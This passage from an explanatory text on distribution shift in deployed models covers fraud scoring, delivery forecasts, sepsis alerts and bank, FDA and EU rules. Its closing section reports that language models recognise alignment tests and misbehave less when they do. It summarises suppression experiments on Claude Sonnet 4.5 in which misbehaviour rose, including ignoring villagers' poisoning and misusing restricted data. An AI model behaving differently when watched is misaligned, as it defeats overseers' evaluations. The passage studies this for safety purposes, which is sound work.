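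*Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) tested several methods on online card payments from two countries, and most did significantly worse on data from 2020 than on data from 2018. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees trained on labelled frauds, lost a lot of accuracy. But it still did best on most of the 2020 data, so a company that switched it off because of the decline might have ended up with something worse. The datasets are two years apart, so the pandemic may not explain the whole difference.

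In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about 35 per cent of banks reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey covered only 26 banks, although they held about 88 per cent of UK bank assets, and it did not measure how much worse the models had become.

### Which failures were covariate shift and which were concept shift

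Bholat and colleagues conclude that the pandemic caused both kinds of shift. Few companies published enough detail to tell the two apart, but one often seems more likely from their descriptions.

Facebook's translation system had to handle terms in people's posts that were new to it. This was mainly covariate shift, because the right translation of a given sentence had not changed. Most of what Excell described was also covariate shift. Customers did some things less often, but a Netflix subscription was no more suspicious than before, and the model kept working.

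The power tools, by contrast, were a case of concept shift. An unusual purchase at a middling price became a weaker reason for suspicion when many honest people took up gardening and repairs. Most of Instacart's problem was also concept shift, since the same item in the same shop at the same hour was now much less likely to be on the shelf.

Faster deliveries caused a concept shift at DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals. With fewer commuters on the road, drivers covered the same distance in less time, and the models that predict delivery times became less accurate, the company's Alok Gupta told Fortune (2021).

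Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on which inputs the model has. If a delivery model already used the current speed of traffic, empty roads would only give it unusually high values of that input. A given distance at a given speed would still take the same time, so the shift would be covariate. A model without that input would face a concept shift. Some factors also became important that hadn't been before. Rael Cline, the head of the advertising consultancy Nozzle, told Heaven that the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an advertisement would buy the product. A company whose bidding model did not use delivery times could not have learned this by monitoring the model's attributions.

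### A fraud score when honest customers stockpile

Suppose an online shop gives each order points for its features and holds the order for checking if the total is 0.6 or more. The table shows how often each feature occurs among honest customers before and after they begin to stockpile.

| Feature | Points | Honest orders before | Honest orders after | Rise in average attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
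| Bulk order | 0.5 | 2% | 20% | 0.09 |
| New address | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 0.03 |
| New product category | 0.2 | 15% | 60% | 0.09 |

When the baseline is an order with none of these features, each feature's attribution equals its points. The average score for honest orders rises from 0.07 to 0.28, and the last column shows how much of that rise comes from each feature.

An order can't reach 0.6 unless it is a bulk order, because the other two features add up to only 0.5. A bulk order also needs at least one of the others. If the features are independent, the share of honest orders that the shop holds is:

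before: 0.02 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.85) = 0.47%

after: 0.20 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.40) = 13.6%

If stockpilers are more likely than other customers to buy new kinds of products, the share could be as high as 20 per cent.

The average attributions of bulk orders and new product categories rose equally, but bulk orders cause more of the false alarms. The shop would hold 1.4 per cent of honest orders if only bulk orders returned to their old frequency, compared with 6.4 per cent if only new product categories did. The attributions of the held orders also show this, because every one of those orders has 0.5 from the bulk feature.

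The attributions do not show that the extra bulk orders are honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are fraudulent, and 50 of those are bulk orders. Before the stockpiling, about 198 honest orders were bulk orders, so 20 per cent of bulk orders were fraudulent. Afterwards, about 1,980 honest orders are bulk orders, and the fraudulent share falls to 2.5 per cent. The model still gives each bulk order a score of 0.5. If thieves had placed the 1,782 extra bulk orders, the attributions for bulk orders would have drifted by the same amount, and the shop would have been right to hold them.

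Labels will eventually distinguish these cases, but someone who knows why bulk orders were suspicious can do it sooner. Thieves buy in bulk to resell. A household normally has no use for 40 packs of toilet paper, but it does during a lockdown. Biometric Update's *How the pandemic changed behavioral biometrics in fraud screening* applies the same reasoning to other warning signs. Mismatched shipping and billing addresses can indicate fraud, as can express shipping, but during the pandemic many people moved and many needed essentials quickly.

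### Changing the score, the cut-off or the rules

The shop could remove the bulk feature, move the cut-off or add an exception. To compare these options, suppose that 60 per cent of fraudulent orders go to a new address and half involve a new product category, with the two again independent. The table gives the results for 10,000 orders, of which 100 are fraudulent.

| Response | Honest orders held | Frauds held |
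|---|---|---|
| None needed (before the stockpiling) | 47 | 40 |
| None | 1,346 | 40 |
| Remove the bulk feature | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it and lower the cut-off to 0.5 | 1,188 | 30 |
| Raise the cut-off to 0.8 | 396 | 30 |
| Ignore bulk when the order is for household staples | 135 | 40 |

Removing only the bulk feature stops the system from flagging any orders, because no order can then reach the 0.6 cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to compensate brings back almost all the false alarms, since many honest customers now buy new kinds of products for new addresses. Keeping the feature and raising the cut-off helps more, but misses bulk frauds sent to a known address.

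The exception for staples does best partly because of two assumptions in the example, that the exception brings the rate of honest bulk orders back to 2 per cent and that thieves do not steal toilet paper. Thieves might start to, because according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a fraudster whose attempt fails is likely to modify it until one succeeds. If every thief who bought in bulk switched to staples, the shop would hold none of their orders. Honest customers also change their habits, but not usually to get around the system.

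Such a fix can also disturb other models. The same paper describes a shop that updates the fraud model it uses at login, which changes the mix of fraudsters who reach the payment page. The shop has then caused a distribution shift for its own payment model.

Instacart's availability model estimates the probability that each item is on the shelf, and customers can order the item only if that probability meets a cut-off. Instacart changed its cut-offs during the pandemic. A higher cut-off hides more items, including some that the shop has, but customers receive a larger share of what they order. Instacart's account, *How Instacart’s Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, explains that models adapt slowly to an abrupt change because they need many observations, and that the company can adjust the cut-offs in the meantime. It can set different cut-offs for different retailers, places and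 product categories.

This flexibility matters because a single cut-off cannot correct how a model ranks items. If the model still assigns toilet paper a higher probability of being in stock than lentils, any cut-off that hides the toilet paper hides the lentils too. A separate cut-off for toilet paper solves that, at least until the shortage moves to another product.

### When attributions suggested the wrong repair

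In a rare published case, DoorDash engineers used attributions to choose a response and then tested it. One of DoorDash's models predicts delivery demand in each region for every half hour, so the company can work out how many drivers it needs. The model had learned that people eat out more from March to May, and it severely underpredicted demand when restaurants closed their dining rooms.

Cai (2020) describes the repair in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*. The team trained one model on pre-pandemic data and another on pandemic data, then compared their Shapley values using SHAP. Features recording past demand, such as the number of orders three days earlier, pushed predictions higher in the pandemic model. According to Cai, demand had been growing, so the model had learned to predict higher demand than in the recent past. This often made it overestimate demand.

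Removing some of these features made the forecasts worse, though it had looked like an obvious improvement. The attributions had shown a real difference between the two models, but not how well a model would do without those features. Recent demand was probably also the model's best evidence of current ordering, even if the model extrapolated too steeply from it.

SHAP was more useful for smaller decisions. The team removed several features whose values had no clear relation to the predictions, which helped slightly. It also replaced the date with the day of the week, and the time of day with how far it was from a mealtime. These replacements helped a lot, and the plots confirmed that the new features were strongly related to predicted demand.

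In a three-week test, the new model's forecasts were in the target range 95 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the old one. The team had changed the settings and the training data as well as the features, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. DoorDash then split its prediction traffic equally between the two models to check the effect on the business before switching completely.

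### How much old data to keep

After an abrupt change, a model trained on old records may learn patterns that no longer hold, but there are few recent records to train on. Instacart cut the training data for its availability model from several weeks to at most ten days. It also recalculated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. Gupta said DoorDash cut the training data for its delivery times from about three months to the last two days or two weeks.

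Cai's team found the opposite for demand. Its old model had used eight weeks of data, and the new one improved significantly when the team extended this to a full year. Using fewer records from before the pandemic, or from its chaotic first weeks, made little difference or made the model worse.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that the demand model received recent demand as an input. It could therefore still learn the effects of Fridays and dinner times from old records without getting the current level of demand wrong. A model trained on old delivery records learned how long a three-mile trip took in heavy traffic, and it could not detect that this time had changed unless its inputs included traffic.

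A short training window also works only if labels arrive quickly. Instacart's shoppers mark items as found or not found while they shop, and DoorDash knows how long a delivery took as soon as it ends. If a fraud team's customers take four weeks to report most frauds, the latest reliable labels on 1 April are for orders from 4 March, before much of the change had happened. Retraining on the ten days up to 4 March would give the team a model that still reflects the old buying patterns but is trained on less data than before.

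### Handing decisions to people

People can take over from a model without new training data. Stitch Fix, an American clothing retailer, uses algorithms to recommend clothes to human stylists, who choose what to send each customer. Pressman (2020) reports in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* that when customers began working from home, the algorithms fell behind and the stylists had to anticipate more of customers' tastes themselves. In one quarter, sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350 per cent.

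Stitch Fix could do this more easily because its stylists already made the final choice. The shop in the fraud example would have more difficulty, because a fallback that depends on people needs enough of them for the bad weeks. The shop used to hold 87 of every 10,000 orders, which take about 7 hours to check at 5 minutes each. After the change it holds 1,386, which take about 115 hours.

People can also keep using a model and correct its forecasts. DoorDash explains in an engineering post that some events are too rare for a model to learn from, so forecasting them can depend on asking the marketing team what it expects to happen next week. DoorDash makes these adjustments in separate steps, either to the data before the model runs or to the forecast afterwards, so they are easy to remove when the event is over.

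In *Here's how to check in on your AI system*, a 2020 article for the World Economic Forum, Hollister argues that understanding what is happening around a system matters more than knowing its technical details. Hollister wants someone with subject knowledge to ask whether the training data still resemble current conditions, and whether something the system ignores has become important. Someone asking the second question would have noticed the delivery times that Cline described.

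### Retraining on conditions that pass

Suppose the shop waits for its labels and retrains its fraud model on orders from the stockpiling period. Before the pandemic, bulk orders were 25 times as common among frauds as among honest orders (50 per cent against 2). During the stockpiling, they were only 2.5 times as common (50 per cent against 20). The new model rightly gives bulk orders much less weight.

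When people later stop stockpiling, honest bulk orders fall back to 2 per cent and a bulk order is again 20 per cent likely to be fraudulent, so the new model lets many of these frauds through. This failure is harder to notice than the original one. When the shop held too many honest orders, customers complained and the checking team fell behind within days. Now the team has less work than usual, and the shop doesn't learn about the frauds until cardholders notice them.

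For this reason, Hollister advised against automatically retraining. It was worth teaching a system to recognise misinformation about COVID-19, because it did a lot of harm and would probably change slowly from then on. But the abrupt changes in what people bought might not last long enough to justify the time and expense of retraining. Conditions were still changing in early June, when protests over the murder of George Floyd affected which American grocery shops were open and what they had in stock, and Vanian reported that Instacart had to retrain continually.

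A company that does retrain can limit the risk by keeping the old model. If it runs both models on each week's orders and compares them as labels arrive, it will see when the old one becomes better again. It can also keep the old data and add an input that distinguishes the two periods, such as the current share of bulk orders. A model trained on both periods could then give a bulk order less weight when bulk orders are common. But this works only if the next crisis resembles the last. If a gang of thieves caused the rise in bulk orders, the model would give each one less weight when it should give it more.

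### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Hospitals had to make a similar decision. Many American hospitals use a model made by the software company Epic to alert staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

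In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared one week of alerts from three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with one week from three weeks after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
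| Patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This is covariate shift, and it would raise the share of patients with an alert even if the model were working perfectly. But the departure of healthier patients can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, and nothing else had changed, the share would have been 14 per cent (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent, and the extra alerts must have come from new patients or from changes in those who stayed.

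The model may have been right about many of them, since over a quarter of the patients admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Alternatively, COVID-19 may have produced the same vital signs and test results as sepsis in patients without the bacterial infections that hospitals' sepsis procedures usually assume, which would be a concept shift. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures can't show which explanation is right, or whether Michigan's pause helped or harmed patients.

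Michigan had reason to pause the model even without knowing its accuracy. Alerts are meant to help busy staff decide whom to see first, and one that flags a fifth of the patients every day doesn't help much. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff and equipment are short, and that health systems need to be able to quickly assess and disable such alerts. After the pause, Michigan's doctors and nurses had to find sepsis without the model.

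Another response is to build a model that makes no prediction for patients whose records are unlike its training data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe one in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. Their model marks such patients as "indeterminate", whether the cause is missing data, errors or a distribution shift. This should prevent some false alarms, but in a pandemic these patients may be a large share of the ward, and staff would have to assess all of them without the model's help.

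Epic has since updated its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across the systems. Staff still received a great many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and set up ways to silence alerts.

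## Deciding whether to release a predictive model

The University of Michigan's hospital had to decide what to do about its sepsis alerts in the middle of a pandemic. A team can work out much of its response before releasing a model, while it still has time to find out why each feature works and what to do if that feature stops working.

### A record for each important feature

A team can organise the evidence by writing a one-page record for each feature that strongly affects the model's output. The record covers why the feature predicts the answer, where it would fail, what happened when the team tested that failure, how the team will notice it in use, and what the fallback is. The table shows a shortened record for bulk orders in the online shop's fraud score.

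| Entry | Bulk orders |
|---|---|
| Why it predicts fraud | Thieves buy in bulk to resell. Households rarely need to. |
| Where it would fail | Honest customers stockpile, or thieves switch to small orders. |
| Test result | When honest bulk orders rise from 2% to 20% in a copy of old data, the shop holds 4.7% of honest orders instead of 0.5%. |
| Monitor | Daily share of bulk orders, normally about 2.5%. Alarm at 5%. |
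| Fallback | Ignore bulk for household staples. If the queue is still too long, staff check the most expensive orders first. |

The shop could have written this in 2019 without foreseeing a pandemic. Someone only had to ask when an honest household's purchases might resemble a thief's, and think of one example, such as a hurricane warning.

Writing the record also reveals a gap in the monitoring. If every thief who buys in bulk switched to small orders, the share of bulk orders would fall only from about 2.5 to 2 per cent, too little to trigger the alarm. The shop would find out weeks later from cardholders' complaints.

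The test also has a weakness, because it changes only one feature at a time. Stockpiling also made the score's other two features more common, so the shop held 13.6 per cent of honest orders, up from 4.7 per cent in the record. If one event would change several features, a team should also test them together.

A team can't keep a useful record for every feature in a model with 400 of them, so it has to choose which ones to record. Average importance is a reasonable guide, but a feature with low average importance can still matter a great deal in predictions for one small group. A few inputs that the model doesn't use may also be worth recording, if an expert thinks the right answer could come to depend on them.

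If nobody can explain why an important feature predicts the answer, nobody can say where it would fail, and the team should treat that as a risk. Even a confident explanation may be wrong, since people can usually think of a plausible reason for a pattern after seeing it. So the entry on where the feature would fail should be specific enough for a test to contradict it.

### The possible decisions

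| Decision | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Release | The reasons behind the main features hold wherever people will use the model, and it did well in tests of the likely failures. |
| Release for some sites or groups | The reasons hold there, and local tests agree. |
| Release with the option to decline | A filter can pick out cases the model is likely to get wrong, and the fallback can handle them. |
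| Retrain without a feature | The feature is a shortcut, and other features carry information that will last. |
| Refuse | An important feature may well fail without anyone noticing in time, or the fallback does better. |

Releasing a model at selected sites requires evidence from each one, but small sites have few cases to test it on. If a hospital tests a model on 40 patients with a disease and the model detects it in 36, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 77 to 96 per cent. If the feature records show that the model relies on a particular blood test, the team can also ask each hospital when it orders that test. A hospital with different ordering habits can wait to use the model until it has more evidence.

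Letting the model decline cases is useful only if the filter that flags them is good at finding the model's mistakes. Suppose the model gains 10 over the fallback on each ordinary case and loses 40 on each case it handles badly. A filter flags 100 cases a week. If 30 of them are bad, using the model on all 100 would lose 500 (70 × 10 − 30 × 40), so it is better to decline them. If only 10 are bad, using the model would gain 500, and declining the cases would forgo that gain. The break-even point is 20 bad cases in 100. The team also has to plan for weeks when a shift makes the filter flag far more cases than usual.

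A team that retrains a model without a shortcut feature should expect a lower score on the old test data, because the shortcut improved that score. In the chest X-ray experiment, choosing the network with the highest score would have meant releasing the wrong one. Removing a column may also achieve little if other columns carry the same information. If the shop deletes "new address" but keeps the delivery postcode and the customer's usual postcode, a retrained model can recover most of the deleted information by comparing the two postcodes. The team therefore has to measure what the retrained model relies on and test it from scratch.

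Rejecting a model also has a downside, because the fallback makes mistakes too. A hospital that rejects a model for predicting pneumonia deaths still has to decide whom to admit, and its doctors' judgement can also become outdated when patients or treatments change. To compare the two fairly, the team must test the fallback on the same cases as the model.

### What faster detection is worth

The choice between these decisions depends partly on how quickly the team would notice a failure. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a week. It gains 10 per case over its fallback in normal conditions and loses 40 per case after a shift. There is a 10 per cent chance of a shift each year. The team now takes eight weeks to notice one, and a new monitor would reduce that to one week. The yearly value of the monitor is

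chance of a shift × weeks saved × cases per week × loss per case = 0.10 × 7 × 1,000 × 40 = 28,000

If the team switches the model off because of a false alarm, it loses the normal gain of 10,000 a week. So 2.8 weeks of needless shutdown a year would cancel the whole benefit.

A team that has a false alarm about every third day, like the one monitoring 400 features, would use up that allowance if each alarm kept the model off for just under four hours. The estimate assumes that the monitor catches every shift. If it catches half of them, it is worth 14,000, or 1.4 weeks of shutdown.

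The team doesn't have to switch the model off at every alarm. It can leave the model running while it investigates. If the investigation takes a week, leaving the model on costs 40,000 if the alarm is real, and switching it off costs 10,000 if the alarm is false. Switching off is better only when the chance that the alarm is real is above

10,000 / (10,000 + 40,000) = 20%

If a real shift happens about once a decade, a monitor that catches every shift and gives one false alarm a year will give about one real alarm and ten false ones in that time. Each alarm therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of being real, so the team should usually keep the model running while it labels a sample of new cases. If a bad case cost 400 instead of 40, switching the model off first would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real shift was above about 2 per cent, so the team should do that before investigating.

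With the original figures, the model is worth releasing even without the new monitor. We assume that a shift comes halfway through the year on average and the team uses the fallback for the rest of that year. The table shows the average yearly gain over always using the fallback, with the original loss per case and with a much larger loss.

| Loss per case after a shift | Noticed in eight weeks | Noticed in one week |
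|---|---|---|
| 40 | 462,000 | 490,000 |
| 1,000 | −306,000 | 394,000 |

Faster detection adds about 6 per cent when the loss is 40, but when the loss is 1,000, the team should release the model only with the faster monitor. Detection time therefore matters most to the release decision when the harm from a failure far exceeds the model's usual benefit, as in some medical uses.

The least certain number is the 10 per cent chance of a shift. A team can rarely calculate it. However, an expert can more easily judge how often a specific event in the feature records occurs, such as a supplier changing a blood test, than how often shifts occur in general. The team can then repeat the calculation with 5 and 20 per cent to see whether the decision changes.

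### US banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7, which had been the main American guidance on the risks of using models in banks for 15 years. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

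The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a violation of the law. The guidance covers statistical models and most other AI, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

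Under the guidance, a bank validates a model in three ways. It checks the model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data. It compares the model's outputs with what later happened. It also monitors whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

The regulators ask for an understanding of the model as part of assessing its conceptual soundness, but they don't prescribe a method. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, they suggest that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore choose the comparison and never measure which features its model relies on. The comparison is a weak substitute when the concern is distribution shift, because two models that rely on the same shortcut would agree with each other.

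Feature records would make some of the regulators' other advice easier to follow. The regulators want banks to consider risks that several models share, such as dependence on the same data or assumption. If a credit bureau changed how it calculates a field, a bank with a searchable file of records could find every model that relies on that field and check them. The regulators also want critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

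The guidance allows something like a restricted release. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The Federal Reserve and its partners also expect banks to validate models they buy, even though the seller may not provide the code or training data. Simple rule-based processes with no statistical or economic theory behind them don't count as models, so the guidance doesn't call for validating a fallback rule of this kind, even though the bank may depend on it in a crisis.

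### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software in the United States. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so repairing a model after a shift is slow. Under a 2022 law, they can ask the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance. According to the FDA's current advice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) described the same three parts.

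Under the version that the FDA published in December 2024, the manufacturer says in advance what will trigger retraining, such as a drift in the data, and what results the new model must achieve. The manufacturer then compares the retrained model with both the original and the latest version. If the new model misses the target and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and leave the change out. The FDA also says that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data, which gives some protection against models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

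A plan can allow different changes at different hospitals if it specifies the local conditions that justify them. This helps when a model needs a new cut-off at one site but works well at another. But the FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes, and a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission. A manufacturer whose plan covers only retraining on new data may therefore have to wait before removing a shortcut it discovers after release. Feature records written before release could help the manufacturer predict which repairs to include in the plan.

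The FDA's recommendations are not binding in themselves, but an authorised plan is legally binding, and a manufacturer that departs from it risks having its device seized.

The evidence for a planned change is mainly about performance. Manufacturers have to give a reason for each change and describe the model, but they can make the change once the model meets the performance target on test data. A retrained model could meet that target by relying on a new shortcut that also works at the test hospitals.

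The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices over their whole lifetime, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft. It includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model. A model card describes the model as a whole, so feature records could accompany it. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), in October 2026 the agency made finishing this guidance one of its top priorities for the following 12 months.

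### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, but most of them do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on a list of sensitive uses, which includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

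The transparency duty is in Article 13 of the act, one of the postponed parts. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known circumstances that could create risks. The entry on where a feature would fail would be useful in those instructions. These duties come closer than the FDA's plans to requiring an understanding of the model, but Article 13 does not require attributions or any other particular method.

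After release, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so they can check that it still meets the act's requirements (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). This is mainly a duty to measure performance, though a provider could include attribution drift in its monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including an optional template.

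The 2026 regulation does not list Article 72 among the postponed parts, so the article appears to apply from the act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, along with most of the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could discourage repairs. A bank that releases a credit model in November 2027 would avoid the new duties as long as it never altered the model, but it might have to comply with all of them if it later found that the model relied on a shortcut and rebuilt the model to remove it.

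### Outcomes or explanations

A sceptic can argue that a hospital should care mainly about whether its patients do better with the model, and less about why. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Outcomes at the site of use also reflect every kind of failure, including those nobody thought to put in a feature record. And explanations have been a poor guide to action. Most people who saw them in the dog-breed experiment did not clearly reject the flawed classifier, and DoorDash's engineers made their forecasts worse by removing features that looked suspicious in the attributions.

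This is a good argument for testing a model where people will use it, but outcomes can arrive months after the prediction and reflect only the conditions that occurred during the test.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models, and only one relies on a shortcut that a certain shift would break. If the shift has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of happening during a six-month trial. In the other 95 per cent of trials, the two models may do equally well, and a longer or larger trial in the same conditions would be just as uninformative. The hospital could tell the models apart in an afternoon by editing the suspected feature.

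A trial can also miss harm that begins only when people act on the model's predictions. If a hospital had recorded the pneumonia model's predictions without showing them to staff, the predictions for asthma patients would have looked right, because those patients would still have received intensive care. A trial in which doctors followed the model could have revealed the problem, but only by putting those patients at risk.

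Rudin's proposal to use readable models avoids some of this dispute, since a team can then get good outcomes from a model it can also inspect. Where no readable model is accurate enough, how much weight to give outcomes and how much to give inspection depends mostly on how quickly labels arrive and how much damage a failure would do before then. A delivery company that learns within an hour how long each trip took can rely largely on outcomes and correct mistakes as it goes. A bank that waits a year to learn whether its loans were bad has much more reason to find out in advance what its model relies on.

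Sometimes a model's performance at a site and the features it relies on support different decisions. If the model does badly at the site, the team should not release it there, even if its features look sensible. If it does well but relies on a feature that may change, the team can reasonably release it with a monitor on that feature and a fallback ready, provided the harm from a late warning would be tolerable.

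## Deciding whether to release a large language model

A fraud model gives an order the same score whether it comes from a customer or a tester. A large language model may respond differently to a tester than to a user, because tests often don't read like real requests. A capable model can represent that difference in its internal activity. If its behaviour depends on the difference, moving from testing to use is itself a distribution shift, and good test results may be poor evidence of how the model will behave after release.

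### When a model can recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The term means that something in the model's output or internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. It need not imply that the model is conscious.

Knowing what a model relies on matters most in tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, such as deceiving a user. Developers often look for it with honeypots, invented situations in which the model has an opportunity to misbehave and nobody seems to be watching. The opportunity has to come up quickly and be hard to miss, which tends to make the situation look contrived.

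The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark made more written remarks about being tested than any model previously tested by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The model's reasoning named Apollo and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions, so recognising a test does not guarantee that a model will behave well in it.

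Developers could expose the chest X-ray networks' shortcut by testing them at another hospital. A new honeypot may not expose a language model's shortcut in the same way, because it may share the features that distinguish other honeypots from real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r₁ of the tests it recognises and a share r₀ of those it doesn't. If it recognises a share p of all tests, then

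rate in tests = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀

Suppose the rate is 0 when the model recognises a test (r₁) and 2 per cent when it doesn't (r₀). In real use there are no tests to recognise, so if the situations are otherwise similar, the true rate is about r₀. If the model recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 1 per cent, half the true rate. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, the measured rate is 0.1 per cent, a twentieth of the true rate.

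Training a model not to recognise tests is difficult. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes removing every example that showed awareness of testing from an early stage of a short training run. Awareness still rose as training went on. The researcher expects the same in any model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well. That leaves developers two ways to measure r₀. They can write tests that the model doesn't recognise, or find and suppress the internal features that represent "this is a test".

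### The suppression experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried suppression before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. It published the results in the model's system card, the long document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The procedure in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* went roughly as follows:

1. Run versions of the model from different stages of training on the same honeypots, and find the internal features that became more active as training progressed.
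2. Read the passages that activate those features to see what they represent. One feature represented "fake or suspicious content".
3. Build further directions by comparing the model's activity on contrasting prompts, such as fictional and real scenarios.
4. Reduce the activity along one of these directions while the model works through a test.
5. Count how often the model misbehaves and how often it writes that it may be in a test.

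Suppression consistently reduced the written remarks, but it increased misaligned behaviour only in some kinds of test. Suppressing some directions had much more effect than suppressing others. In the most effective of these experiments, the model still misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

A snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 saved partway through training was more sensitive than the final model. Almost every direction reduced its remarks about testing to zero, and its misaligned behaviour rose more. On some honeypots it did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests probably explained some of the improvement during training, but that the model's behaviour had also improved for other reasons.

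The researchers also used suppression in 50 longer scenarios, in which another AI model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine and learned that toxic runoff was reaching villages. Normally it said this looked like a test and declined to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning. In another, it normally refused to train a system on private data marked "do not use", but with the feature suppressed it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy.

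In most of the extra misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions or a leading situation. It did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted. Anthropic points out that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Either explanation is a concern for a release decision, since a model that needs this reminder won't get it in real use.

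### What else suppression might change

A model with altered activity is not quite the model the developer plans to release. Suppression could make it behave worse by damaging something unrelated to test recognition, so the researchers needed comparisons.

In the 50 scenarios, the strongest effects of suppressing test recognition were well outside the range produced by suppressing randomly chosen features at the same strength. This is good evidence that general damage to the model didn't cause those effects, because if suppression merely confused the model, it should have done about as badly with random features suppressed.

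The comparison with a random direction can't rule out that the researchers' direction combines two things. Suppose one number in the model's activity represents "this is a test", another represents "this would be wrong", and both are 3. Subtracting 3 times the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), so the model still represents the wrongness. But if the researchers' direction is actually (1, 1), subtracting 3 times it leaves (0, 0). The model might then misbehave because it no longer represents the act as wrong, rather than because it no longer recognizes the test. The control wouldn't reveal this, because subtracting a random direction among thousands of numbers would barely change either one.

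Anthropic accepts that it cannot rule this out, but thinks it is unlikely because the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, and the passages that activated the features did not seem to be about ethics.

The feature may also do more than recognise tests, since "fake or suspicious content" is a broader category than "this is a test". Without it, a model might believe whatever it reads and follow instructions it should question, and much of the extra misbehaviour was of this kind. One way to check would be to suppress the feature in realistic conversations where the model shows no sign of recognising a test. If the model behaved worse there too, the feature would be doing something besides recognising tests.

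Suppression also shows only that changing a feature can affect behaviour, not that the feature normally does. To study normal behaviour, the researchers ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each of 100 honeypots without changing its activity. They used the snapshot because the final model left too few runs that didn't mention testing. In the snapshot's runs that didn't mention testing, the activity of four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Test recognition therefore explained a small part of why the snapshot's behaviour varied between runs.

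When Anthropic later tried suppression on another Claude model, remarks about testing became less common but misaligned behaviour hardly changed. The model may have behaved well whether or not it recognised a test. Alternatively, suppression may have removed remarks but left enough recognition to affect behaviour. This second explanation is harder to dismiss because some remarks remained.

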